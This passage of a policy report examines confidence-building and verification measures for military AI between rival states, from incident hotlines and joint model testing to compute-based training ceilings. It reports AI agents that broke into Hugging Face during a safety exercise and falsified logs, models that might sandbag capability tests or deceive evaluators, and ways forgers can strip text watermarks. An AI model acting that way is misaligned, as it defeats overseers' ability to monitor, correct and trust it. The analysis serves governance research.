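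Only China, the United States, India and Russia have destroyed satellites in this way since 2007, and of the four only the United States had made the promise by the end of 2023. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution, and India abstained. Because a breach would be visible, other states can be more confident in those that have promised, but this does not persuade the rest to join.

No state is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after the American pledge. That is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because the tests were already rare. The four countries carried out one test each between 2007 and 2021, a combined rate of about 0.27 a year. If tests had continued at random at that rate, the chance of three years without one would have been about 45%.

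### How far these lessons apply to AI

States seem to have been more likely to use these measures when reporting was easy, when an office responded to them, and when others could see a breach. The evidence comes from only a handful of cases, and the effects of these conditions are hard to separate from the effect of how much a state had to give up.

The BWC forms suggest that reporting is most burdensome in the first year, and that training can reduce the burden. Reporting on AI could take less work because developers already test their models and write up the results. But a ministry that wanted those results could not order a company or another ministry to provide them, and the official responsible for the biological forms has the same problem. Easy reporting can also be a sign that the reports have little value, since a government does the least work when it ticks "nothing new to declare".

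Forms about AI would go out of date much faster than the biological ones. At the August 2025 meeting, Ireland welcomed the idea of reviewing the biological forms every five years, but a form about AI models written in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT. Rivals who exchange such forms would do better to keep the group small and update the questions on a fixed date each year. They should also name someone to read the answers and let that person ask about anything that looks wrong.

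A contact office is the easiest of these measures to adapt to AI. It needs no agreed definition of AI and reveals few secrets. Two governments can test it by sending a message and timing the reply. But the people who understand an AI malfunction may work for a company, so the duty officer must be able to reach both the defence ministry and the company's engineers at night. Cyber specialists had been contacting one another for years before diplomats drew up their directories. AI developers have had less time to form such habits, and a government may have to create an office where none exists.

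The anti-satellite pledge was easy to check because a breach leaves a visible cloud of debris, but that visibility is the hardest feature to reproduce for AI. A state can secretly train a forbidden model without producing anything so visible, so limits on models need other methods of verification. The pledge is a better precedent for rules about what AI-enabled weapons do in the open. If a navy promises to keep its uncrewed boats out of a disputed strait, the coastguard on the other side can see whether it has kept that promise without knowing anything about the boats' software.

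## Which additive measures have been designed for AI?

Participants in a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab proposed seven additive measures for foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-4 that developers can adapt to many tasks. The workshop proceedings describe the measures and their weaknesses.

| Measure | Who sends what to whom | Misreading it should prevent | How it can fail |
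|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | One government calls another about a dangerous event | Mistaking a machine's error for a leader's order | Nobody answers, or the caller does not yet know what happened |
| Incident sharing | Companies or ministries report failures and near misses to each other or to a shared office | Mistaking a known fault for an attack | Nobody has agreed what counts as an incident |
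| System card | A developer publishes a model's intended uses, known limits and test results | Overrating or underrating the model | Outsiders cannot check the results |
| Content provenance and watermarks | A developer or ministry attaches a mark to its images, recordings or text | Mistaking a forgery for a real statement | Forgers remove or copy the mark |
| Joint red teaming | Testers from several countries probe a model and compare findings | Relying on rumours about what the model can do | Testers learn how to misuse it |
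| Table-top exercise | Officials from both sides act out an invented crisis | Misjudging how the other side would respond | Players conceal their real plans |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Laboratories send each other test questions and examples of requests a model should refuse | Comparing safety claims that rest on different tests | The law forbids sharing the most relevant questions |

### Calling and reporting

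After an accident that involves AI, the caller may not know whether a person or a machine was responsible. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the advanced Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The workshop proceedings put part of the blame on Aegis for identifying the airliner as a military aircraft. The US Navy's investigators took weeks to report, and concluded that the system had worked and the crew had misread its data. The captain of a nearby ship had correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis more than his own judgment and kept quiet.

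If Washington had called Tehran that afternoon, it could not have truthfully explained what had gone wrong. In a first call, a state can honestly report only what has happened and what it is doing about it. The explanation has to come later, which is a good reason for states to agree beforehand on who will send it and when.

A state may leave a working hotline unanswered. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. Some researchers thought Chinese officers saw such openness as a disadvantage, while another thought nobody wanted to be blamed for passing on bad news.

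The workshop participants also worried that a third power could exploit a crisis call between two others. Software may soon be able to hold a live conversation in a leader's voice, so the operators at each end will need a way to confirm who is calling. A text link like the 1963 teletype hotline may have an advantage over a voice line here, because there is no voice to imitate.

Incident sharing is meant to begin well before a crisis. Airlines and hospitals exchange reports of near misses so that others can avoid the same mistake. The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain misunderstood its new touchscreen controls, which contributed to a 2017 collision with a tanker off Singapore that killed ten sailors. Any navy with similar controls would have wanted to know about earlier confusion on the bridge, but a rival would also have wanted to know so that it could exploit the weakness.

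Public databases of AI incidents existed by 2023 but consisted mainly of journalists' reports. The workshop participants wanted a separate database for international security, focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. They could not agree on what should count as an incident, but suggested distinguishing the appearance of a new and dangerous ability in a model from large-scale misuse of the model. A company may be the only one to observe a new ability, while outsiders can find evidence of misuse such as the mass sending of faked messages.

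Other industries protect those who report problems by removing names or using a trusted third party. Removing names would work less well for the most advanced models, because so few companies make them that readers could often guess which one had the problem. A third party would need funding and enough staff to check what it received.

### Labels on content and machines

In March 2022 a fake video circulated in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Content provenance, a record of where a picture came from and how people edited it, can expose such forgeries. A group of companies including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed a standard under which software attaches this record to the picture with a cryptographic signature. If someone alters the picture, it no longer matches the signature.

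A watermark is a pattern within the content itself. To watermark text, a developer can make its model slightly favour words from a secret list. Suppose the list contains half of all words, so that an ordinary 200-word message has about 100 words from it. The odds of such a message having 140 by chance are less than one in ten million. But if a forger rewrites half of a watermarked message that has 140, the count falls to about 120, which roughly one ordinary message in 350 would reach. An analyst who checks thousands of messages a day and flags every one that reaches 120 would raise false alarms daily.

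Forgers can also degrade the watermark in an image by compressing the file, or add a watermark to something real. A government could put an AI watermark on genuine footage of its soldiers firing on civilians, then dismiss the footage as fake. Governments that don't want their actions traced have little reason to support watermarking.

The participants said a state can start by marking its own diplomatic and security material, without waiting for other states. If a foreign ministry signed every video it released, other governments would have grounds to doubt an unsigned one. The ministry would have to be consistent, because one genuine but unsigned announcement would undo much of the benefit.

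In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed marking machines to show how autonomous they are. A navy could mark a vessel with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. Ships have long carried identifying markings, and for centuries the law on capturing ships in wartime included rules about them. Fighter pilots can also signal to a rival by tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath.

The rival can see that those missiles are real, but it cannot tell by looking whether a boat's lights accurately reflect its software. A state might mark a crewed boat as autonomous so that it could later blame a provocation on the computer. Honest marks can also mislead. Suppose a boat shows a blue light when someone steers it remotely and a yellow one when it steers itself. If it loses its radio link but the light stays blue, a nearby captain may wait for a human response that won't come. Horowitz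 and Scharre warned that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

### Describing tests and deployments

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that armed forces publish how they test AI systems without revealing what they can do. The United States already encourages other countries to review whether new weapons are lawful, but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. The workshop participants proposed disclosing minimum safety standards, or naming the officials who must approve a worrying system. Naming the officials would let a rival know whom to ask while revealing almost nothing about the weapon.

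If the exchange succeeds, it may make a rival's weapons more effective. Better testing makes drones less likely to stray across a border, but also more likely to find their targets in a war. Horowitz and Scharre thought each government had to judge whether a rival's unsafe AI or its improved AI was the greater threat. They expected less danger if governments described only their general procedures. They also suggested joint civilian research on AI safety, which they compared with the joint American and Soviet space flight of 1975. A rival's armed forces might also use what its scientists learned from this research.

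A system card also reports what tests found. For military systems, the workshop participants wanted cards to cover how operators might rely too much on a model. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, as an autonomous weapon that had been used in combat in Libya. Experts argued about how much the drone had done by itself. They could have learned from a published card what it was designed to do without an operator, but not whether its operators had used it that way.

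Many cards describe a base model, which the company trains further to make it safer before releasing it. Outsiders who test the public version therefore cannot reproduce the results on the card.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles, under which states would share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a way to ask questions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz renewed the idea as a forum for information about military systems that use machine learning. Officers could, for example, ask about another state's new patrol boat before one of their ships encountered it.

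### Two rivals exchange test results

Countries A and B, which dispute their border, could exchange test results for the language models that both armies use to summarise border-post reports for the officer on night duty. The workshop participants warned that such summaries can include events that never happened. If A's summary wrongly reported an attack by B, A might attack B in response.

States A and B decide to measure how often each model describes an attack that is not in the reports it was given. They do not measure how often it misses a real attack, because that result would show a rival how to attack unnoticed. Each side then writes 100 sets of fictional border reports.

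Before they swap these questions, each side sends the other a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code computed from the model's file. Any change to the file would change the code, so A cannot train its model on B's questions and then pass it off as the version it committed to.

In a joint test, state A's engineers run the model on A's computers while two observers from state B watch the questions go in and the summaries come out. The observers do not see the training data or the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A's observers then do the same in B. Shoker and colleagues suggested private exercises of this kind, which they compared to diplomatic war games. They suggested that the two sides wait to exchange their testers' own prompts until they trusted each other more.

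State A reports that its model invented an attack in 6 of the 200 tests, and that 5 of those 6 involved garbled radio messages. It also reports the date, the model version, and whether a person checks each summary before the duty officer acts on it.

**Replying.** B has 30 days to ask questions, and a named official has to read the report. B asks for ten more tests with garbled messages. Its engineers also try the same messages on B's own model and find that it makes the same mistake, which they can correct.

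The figure B receives is imprecise, because six errors in 200 tests are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Even a perfect score would be consistent with a rate of 1.5%, and at that rate a model that wrote 1,000 summaries a day would invent 15 attacks a day. These calculations also assume that the fictional test reports resemble real ones, which may not be true in a crisis.

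A could still cheat by testing a more reliable model than the one its officers use. B could detect this from the fingerprint only if it could later check a computer at a border post. Without observers, A could also do several runs of 200 tests and report only the best. If its true error rate were 5%, it would average ten errors per run, but the best of five runs would typically have only six. The two governments can prevent this selective reporting by fixing the number of runs in advance and letting observers count them.

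In a test of ability, such as finding vulnerabilities in software, a state might want its model to do badly so that its rival underestimates it. Observers would have trouble detecting this because they would see only wrong answers. Results about a model's faults are easier to believe than results about its abilities, because a government rarely gains by inventing a fault in its own system.

### Objections to sharing results

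Testers can try only a small part of what a large model might do, so a good result cannot show that the model is safe. A bad result is more useful, because once one state's observers have seen the other's model invent an attack, they know it can happen, however many other tests the model passed. Incomplete testing is therefore less of a problem for an exchange that concentrates on finding and repeating failures than for one that compares overall scores.

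Reports can also expose weaknesses. If B learns from a report that A's model misreads garbled messages, B could jam A's radios to cause a false alarm, although it would then risk being the target of A's response. A could reduce the danger by having a person check every summary of a garbled message.

The questions used to test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon can themselves teach a dangerous skill, because testers have to ask about the steps where an amateur would get stuck. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation on such tests could leak sensitive information about national security. It finds that research on protocols and research on ways to verify what AI developers do are better suited to cooperation between rivals.

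American export controls already restrict some of this information, and the workshop participants reported that many laboratories avoid the problem by testing only with uncontrolled information. They still saw value in sharing public but hard-to-find material, and thought it safer to begin before models could discover new dangerous compounds. A and B's border reports contain no information of this kind, which is one reason to start with a test like theirs.

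A state may also lie when it reports a malfunction. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. AI agents carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step.

Suppose A's aircraft cross the border one night and A calls B to blame a false summary. Before the call, B thought there was a 30% chance that the crossing was deliberate. An honest A would give this explanation 95% of the time, but a dishonest A might give it 80% of the time, so the call should lower B's estimate only to about 27%.

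The earlier exchange of results can make the call more persuasive. B knows that garbled messages cause A's model to report attacks that aren't happening, and its own receivers confirm that reception was terrible that night. If reception is that bad in 60% of genuine failures but on only 10% of the nights A might choose for a raid, B's estimate of the chance that the raid was deliberate should fall to about 6%. But A might deliberately wait for bad reception. If reception were that bad on half the nights A chose, B's estimate would fall only to about 23%. A disclosed fault is therefore most useful to B when A could not easily arrange the conditions that cause it.

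A could also send B the model's records from that night, but the records may be false even if A is honest. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into it during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. A would need to keep its records on a separate system that the model could not alter.

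### Why laboratories have to take part

A government cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Even an American official with a direct line to every foreign capital would have had no explanation to offer during those four days. In another case that VOA describes, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to a rival of the United States, the breach might have looked like espionage.

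Laboratories also hold most of the test results. They know how a model changed between versions, and their engineers may be the only people who can reproduce a failure. An army that adapts a commercial model may still have to ask the company whether a fault comes from the original model or from the army's changes.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. Two governments could then agree on a notification threshold, the level of seriousness at which one must tell the other about an incident. Voluntary reporting would leave gaps, because a company that reports a failure may face lawsuits or lose customers while a competitor stays silent.

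The experts VOA interviewed differed on the threshold. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or internet resources in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning than Chan's but produce more messages about incidents that had harmed nobody.

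A government also needs its own technical staff to question a company's account and to understand a message from abroad. In 2024 Shoker and colleagues thought the American AI Safety Institute, which then tested advanced models for the government, would need far more than the $10 million suggested in the Senate. Its British counterpart had received £100 million. Companies were offering machine-learning specialists pay in the high six figures and hiring them faster than a government department could. The two institutes also had little to do with relations between armed forces, and the British one limited its work on misuse to individuals and non-state groups.

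Some governments have since introduced mandatory incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to its AI Office since August 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. That deadline is far too slow for a crisis, and the office does not handle relations with foreign governments, so someone would still have to pass the report to a federal official who could warn another country.

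### What was in use by late 2026

System cards are the most widely used of the workshop's proposals. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regularly publishing them, or similar documents, with major models. The California law also requires large developers to publish information about a new model's intended uses and risks when they release it. Anyone can read these documents, including a rival's intelligence service, but they mainly describe commercial products and reveal little about how an army has adapted the same model.

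Labelling has also spread through national law. Since September 2025, China has required online services to mark AI-generated content with a visible label for users and a hidden one in the file. The rule might help a foreign ministry trace a suspicious video, though it was not written to reassure foreign governments.

Government institutes test AI models together, but mainly with institutes from friendly states. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. An international network of institutes has since run joint tests, including tests of AI agents in 2025. Its founding members included the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The workshop participants suggested Locked Shields, a yearly cyber-defence exercise, as a model for joint red teaming. It drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries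 in 2022, but a NATO-affiliated centre hosts it.

These tests can still help allies agree on methods they might later offer to a rival. A test that works in several languages and on several companies' models would be easier to propose to another government than one written in Washington for American products.

A state can sometimes test a rival's model without any agreement, because some developers publish their models' weights. In September 2025 the renamed American institute reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to manipulate into following malicious instructions than the American models it used for comparison. The American commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. A government that publishes such results as an argument for its own industry is unlikely to reassure the other side.

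The United States and China have begun to plan measures, including the incident channel announced in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging test methods requires less trust than exchanging results, since neither side has to reveal how its models performed, but it would leave each government guessing how often the other's models fail.

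## Which restrictive measures have been designed for AI, and can they be checked?

Proposals to restrict AI would limit what states use it for, how their autonomous machines behave, or how powerful a model anyone may train. They differ greatly in how easily an outsider could detect a breach.

| Proposal | Rule | What a breach would look like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | A person, not software, decides to launch | A command system that can send a launch order by itself | Almost nobody outside that system |
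| Ban on uncrewed nuclear launchers | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, ships or submarines | A nuclear bomb aboard a drone | Satellites could see the drone but not the bomb |
| Closed areas | No autonomous weapons in an agreed area | An autonomous boat inside the area | Coastguards and radar crews |
| Autonomous-incidents agreement | Machines keep clear of other states' forces and do not fire first | An uncrewed boat cuts across a ship's bow | The ship's crew |
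| Training ceiling | Nobody trains a model with more than an agreed amount of computation | A secret training run | Satellites, electricity suppliers, chip makers and the laboratory's staff |
| Pause triggered by tests | Developers slow down once a model shows a dangerous ability | A laboratory carries on, or hides the test result | Evaluators inside the laboratory |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

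CNAS suggests that nuclear powers agree to keep people in control of every launch decision, so that a faulty computer could not start a nuclear war by itself. The rule would forbid a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system reportedly worked partly this way.

Some governments might have reason to refuse. A state that fears a surprise attack on its capital may see a dead hand as a guarantee of retaliation, which lets its leaders wait when a warning is ambiguous. CNAS acknowledges that leaders without that guarantee might be quicker to fire first or respond to a false alarm.

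States also disagree about what human control means. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. But states have not fully spelled out which actions those are, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

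In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025), Lin imagines software that analyses satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way, and advises the national leader with high confidence. The leader still decides, so the government has kept its promise to leave the decision to a human, but everything the leader knows about the attack comes from the software. In November 1979, a training tape accidentally loaded into an operational American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI system relying on the same data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack.

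Governments could not detect a breach of a promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, because they cannot see inside one another's command systems. CNAS replies that this may not matter much. A government that wants people in control for its own reasons can make the promise without first checking what its rivals do. In the model used earlier, such a government loses almost nothing by complying alone, so it needs very little trust. A rival that secretly automated its launches would be equally dangerous whether or not the first government had made the promise.

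A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches, like the one the American and Chinese presidents made in November 2024, may change very little about how anyone runs a nuclear force if only governments that already do this make it. It could still make it harder for a later government to automate launches quietly.

CNAS also proposes banning uncrewed nuclear launch platforms, meaning craft, such as bombers and submarines, that are meant to return. The ban would not cover missiles, bombs or torpedoes, which make a one-way trip. Su and colleagues suggest a broader ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal, since they believe that no state yet operates one. The difference could matter for Poseidon, the nuclear-armed undersea drone that Russia is reportedly developing. The CNAS ban would not cover Poseidon if it is in effect a long-range torpedo, but the broader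 SIPRI ban would cover it if it steered itself.

Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to include every autonomous craft able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could call its drone conventional and load a nuclear bomb later. The wider rule would be easier to check, because satellites can photograph an aircraft but not the inside of its bomb bay. But an air force would have to give up conventional drones it may want much more than nuclear ones.

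### Areas closed to autonomous weapons

CNAS suggests that states could keep autonomous systems out of demilitarised zones, airliner routes, and disputed waters or airspace. A coastguard could easily see a boat enter such an area, but might not know whether it was steering itself or being steered by someone ashore.

Closed areas are hardest to agree on where they would do the most good, because a navy that withdraws its machines from a disputed strait may seem to be giving up its government's claim to it. CNAS therefore expects closed areas to work best where both governments already accept that a dispute exists and their forces have ways of avoiding each other.

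States could also restrict targets rather than places. Su and colleagues want nobody to use uncrewed systems against nuclear infrastructure. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Anyone with satellite photographs could see the damage, so verification would not have been the main obstacle to such a rule. Ukraine had little reason to spare the bombers, because Russia was using them to attack it.

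### An incidents agreement for machines

The incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed would set rules for how autonomous aircraft, boats and vehicles behave when they meet another state's forces, as well as sharing information about deployments. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set similar rules for captains and pilots. Su and colleagues also cite a 1989 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to avoid dangerous military activities. They prefer limits on behaviour because states are unlikely to give up whole categories of AI that might bring them an advantage.

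These rules are easier to verify than most limits on AI because, as CNAS points out, other states can watch what a machine does even though they cannot read its code. If an uncrewed boat cuts across a frigate's bow, the frigate's crew can film it. The film would show a breach whether the cause was an order, a fault or a badly trained model.

Su and colleagues also want rules for autonomous submarines, since encounters with them could threaten the missile submarines on which nuclear deterrence depends. Breaches would be much harder to observe under water. A navy that published a sonar recording to prove one would also reveal how well it can hear, so some would probably go unreported.

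CNAS thinks the best rules enforce themselves, because breaking them provokes a response that hurts the rule-breaker. For example, an army that kills soldiers who surrender will soon face enemies who fight to the death. A possible rule for autonomous systems is "shoot second", under which no machine fires unless someone has fired at it. A government could announce this policy on its own. If everyone adopted it and every machine worked as intended, no machine would start a fight.

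But machines may wrongly detect an attack. If two rivals' boats met 1,000 times a year, and each boat had a one in 10,000 chance of making this mistake at each meeting, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a year would be about 18%. Under the rule, the other boat would then fire back. A shoot-second agreement therefore needs a pause or a human decision before the machine fires back, but a cheap boat that one hit would sink might not survive long enough to do so.

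Rules fail when obeying them is too dangerous. Older laws of naval war expected warships to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking the ship. In the First World War, submarines could do this only by surfacing, where they were easy to attack. According to CNAS, attempts to regulate submarines failed, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that makes drones slow down near enemy ships might hold in peacetime and be abandoned on the first day of a war, but the agreement is mainly meant to prevent peacetime accidents.

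### Ceilings and pauses on training

Some proposals would restrict how developers train the most powerful AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would prohibit large-scale training but let data centres keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would therefore have to determine whether chips were being used for prohibited training or for permitted services.

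War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a milder agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and allow the run to be monitored. This is closer to an additive measure, because either side could still train a model of any size. The declarations would warn both governments that a more powerful model was coming, which would reduce the harm from being surprised.

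In 2026 people inside the AI companies began calling for ways to slow down. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory with the same access as an employee, and that checkpoints take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities.

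Opinion outside the companies was more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the staff's letter. They found evidence that AI research is on its way to full automation, but were less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. If pacing became necessary, they would have the government define danger thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They were not certain that this would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulated badly.

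Their version would disrupt business less than a complete halt, but would be harder for a foreign government to check. A company's data centre uses less power when training stops, but there is no change visible from outside when the company moves the same engineers and chips to safer research.

An evaluator inside the laboratory could see the change, but a rival government would also have to trust the evaluator. An American inspector's report on Anthropic might reassure the US government but do little to reassure the Chinese government. The report also would not cover models that an army trained for itself.

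The proposals also met political resistance. In the Russian-language article *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, The Insider reports that China's foreign ministry accused American AI executives of stoking confrontation, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Better verification would not remove that objection, because China could be sure the United States was complying and still dislike the terms.

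### Why restraint is hard to prove

Restrictions are harder to check than promises to notify. If state A promises to announce its drone flights to state B, B can see whether the announcements arrive. But if A promises not to train a powerful model, B receives nothing whether or not A keeps the promise, so B has to look for signs of training and decide how much to conclude if it finds none.

How much an unsuccessful search should reassure a state depends on how good the search is. Suppose state B thinks there is a 50% chance that state A has a secret training site, and B's search would find such a site 60% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, B should still think there is a 29% chance that the site exists. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the remaining chance is about 5%.

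Additive measures share some of this problem, since B also needs to know that A is not making unannounced flights. But B only has to watch one stretch of border for those, whereas a forbidden training run could take place anywhere in A's territory or in a third country where A rents computers.

Nuclear inspectors have relied on physical evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems. Researchers are trying to predict what a model will do from its internal numbers, but their methods are not yet conclusive.

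Software is also easy to copy and replace. A navy can replace the program on a patrol boat the day after an inspector approves it. If a government deletes a forbidden model while inspectors watch, a copy may remain elsewhere. If a rule restricts a model's purpose, even an honest inspection of the right model may reveal little about compliance, because a model that plans a supermarket's deliveries could also plan supplies for an invasion.

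Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. Both see a role for confidence-building measures in the meantime.

### Lin's objection and its limits

Lin believes the difficulty is permanent, at least for agreements limiting AI in nuclear command or for other military purposes, which he calls "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites cannot detect AI development, which happens indoors and mostly for civilian reasons. On-site inspectors would not help much either, because they would have to read the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise its purpose. A state would also give up potentially useful technology without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

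He recommends that governments restrain themselves instead. AI is less risky in a nuclear force when mistakes matter little, people have time to review its output, someone can check that output against known facts, and the rest of the system works without it. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on these tests, but software that picks targets during an attack does badly. A government can apply the tests to its own plans without asking what other governments are doing.

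Lin's argument is close to the CNAS argument about human control, though Lin distinguishes more clearly between two dangers. Self-restraint protects a country from mistakes by its own AI, but not from a rival that uses AI to find its hidden missile submarines. The rival has every reason to keep that advantage, so in this second case, promises that serve each state's own interest cannot replace verification.

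Lin's objection is strongest against rules about what software is for. It is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, because an inspector would not need to know the purpose of a very large run to establish that it had taken place. Such runs need many chips and a lot of electricity.

### Finding a large training run

If the ceiling were 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a developer would have to hide about 32,000 chips to finish a run of that size in 90 days. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the run requires 250 billion chip-seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for a sizeable town.

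A large data centre is difficult to hide from satellites or an electricity company. With serious effort, states could verify rules about data centres within a few years, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study led from Oxford. The study predicts severe political barriers to checking the AI in mobile weapons, since few armies would let a rival open up their drones.

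After finding the building, inspectors would still need to know whether its chips stayed there, whether its owner reported every large computing job, and whether the reports were true. Researchers have proposed different tools for checking each.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the two sides count chips by jointly watching the entrances to data centres. It rates this as highly feasible in under two years, because the existing fences and cameras would probably be enough. Inspectors might also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to check that nobody removes, adds or alters any. The START treaty on nuclear missiles is a precedent for such continuous monitoring.

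The draft treaty would allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre could run a chatbot but would be too slow for large-scale training. This works because thousands of chips training one model have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions can work in small groups with little traffic between them. The draft also mentions power draw, heat and network traffic as clues to whether a site is training models, though these are harder to interpret if the site mixes old and new chips. Laboratories also train models partly on answers that models generate, which blurs the line between training and use.

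*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. If the inspected state later claimed that the cluster had been doing something else, the claim would contradict the record. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, which is useful because each would suspect a hidden flaw in a chip the other had supplied. The record is only raw evidence, so someone still has to check that the declared work matches it and that the work was allowed.

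*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters. Inspectors could check a few randomly chosen racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, for tampering with the remote monitoring. Such spot checks work well against big violations. At 72 chips to a rack, the forbidden run above would need about 450 racks. In a data centre with 2,000 racks, inspecting 20 would find at least one of the 450 more than 99% of the time, provided the inspectors could recognise tampering. If the cheat used only 20 racks, the same inspection would miss them all about 82% of the time, but the run would take more than five years.

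A harsher option in the draft treaty would let its Executive Council remotely disable chips if it could not verify that their owner was complying. Any state that accepted this would give an international body the power to switch off part of its economy, and would worry that others might learn to do the same.

### Small sites and better algorithms

These methods work less well as violations get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the graphics chips used in AI, criticises earlier proposals for not addressing how small a violation must be before checking becomes impossible. It divides the problem into keeping states and chips within the agreement, stopping uncontrolled purchases, and finding hidden equipment. Existing methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they can find one the size of a single rack.

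At present one hidden rack poses little threat to a training ceiling, because it would need about 110 years to complete the run in the calculation above. Several hundred racks in different cities would pose one if the developer could connect them well enough, and each site might look like an ordinary office's computer room.

A greater difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, in five years a developer could match today's 32,000-chip run with about 1,000 chips, which fit in 14 racks and draw 1.4 megawatts. Negotiators could lower the ceiling each year, but it would then apply to many more companies and universities.

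The alternative is to restrict the research itself. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways states might verify such a restriction, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and espionage. He acknowledges that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable. A few people with modest equipment can do some important research, so verifying such a limit would depend heavily on insiders willing to report violations, who would face much greater risk in some countries than in others.

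Measuring total computation may be inadequate, even for large sites. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that it would not be enough to check only broad totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the share of chips used for training. A training run that produces a weather forecaster can use as much computation as one that produces a tool for breaking into computers.

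Amodei's checkpoints would avoid this problem by testing what a model can do, but evaluation has its own weaknesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence for now. Its *Summary* (2026) finds that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but says evaluators might catch up if progress slowed. The Indian Express reports that China's official safety guidance lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks. A model that hid its abilities could pass a checkpoint even if the company and the inspector were both honest.

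### What inspectors would learn

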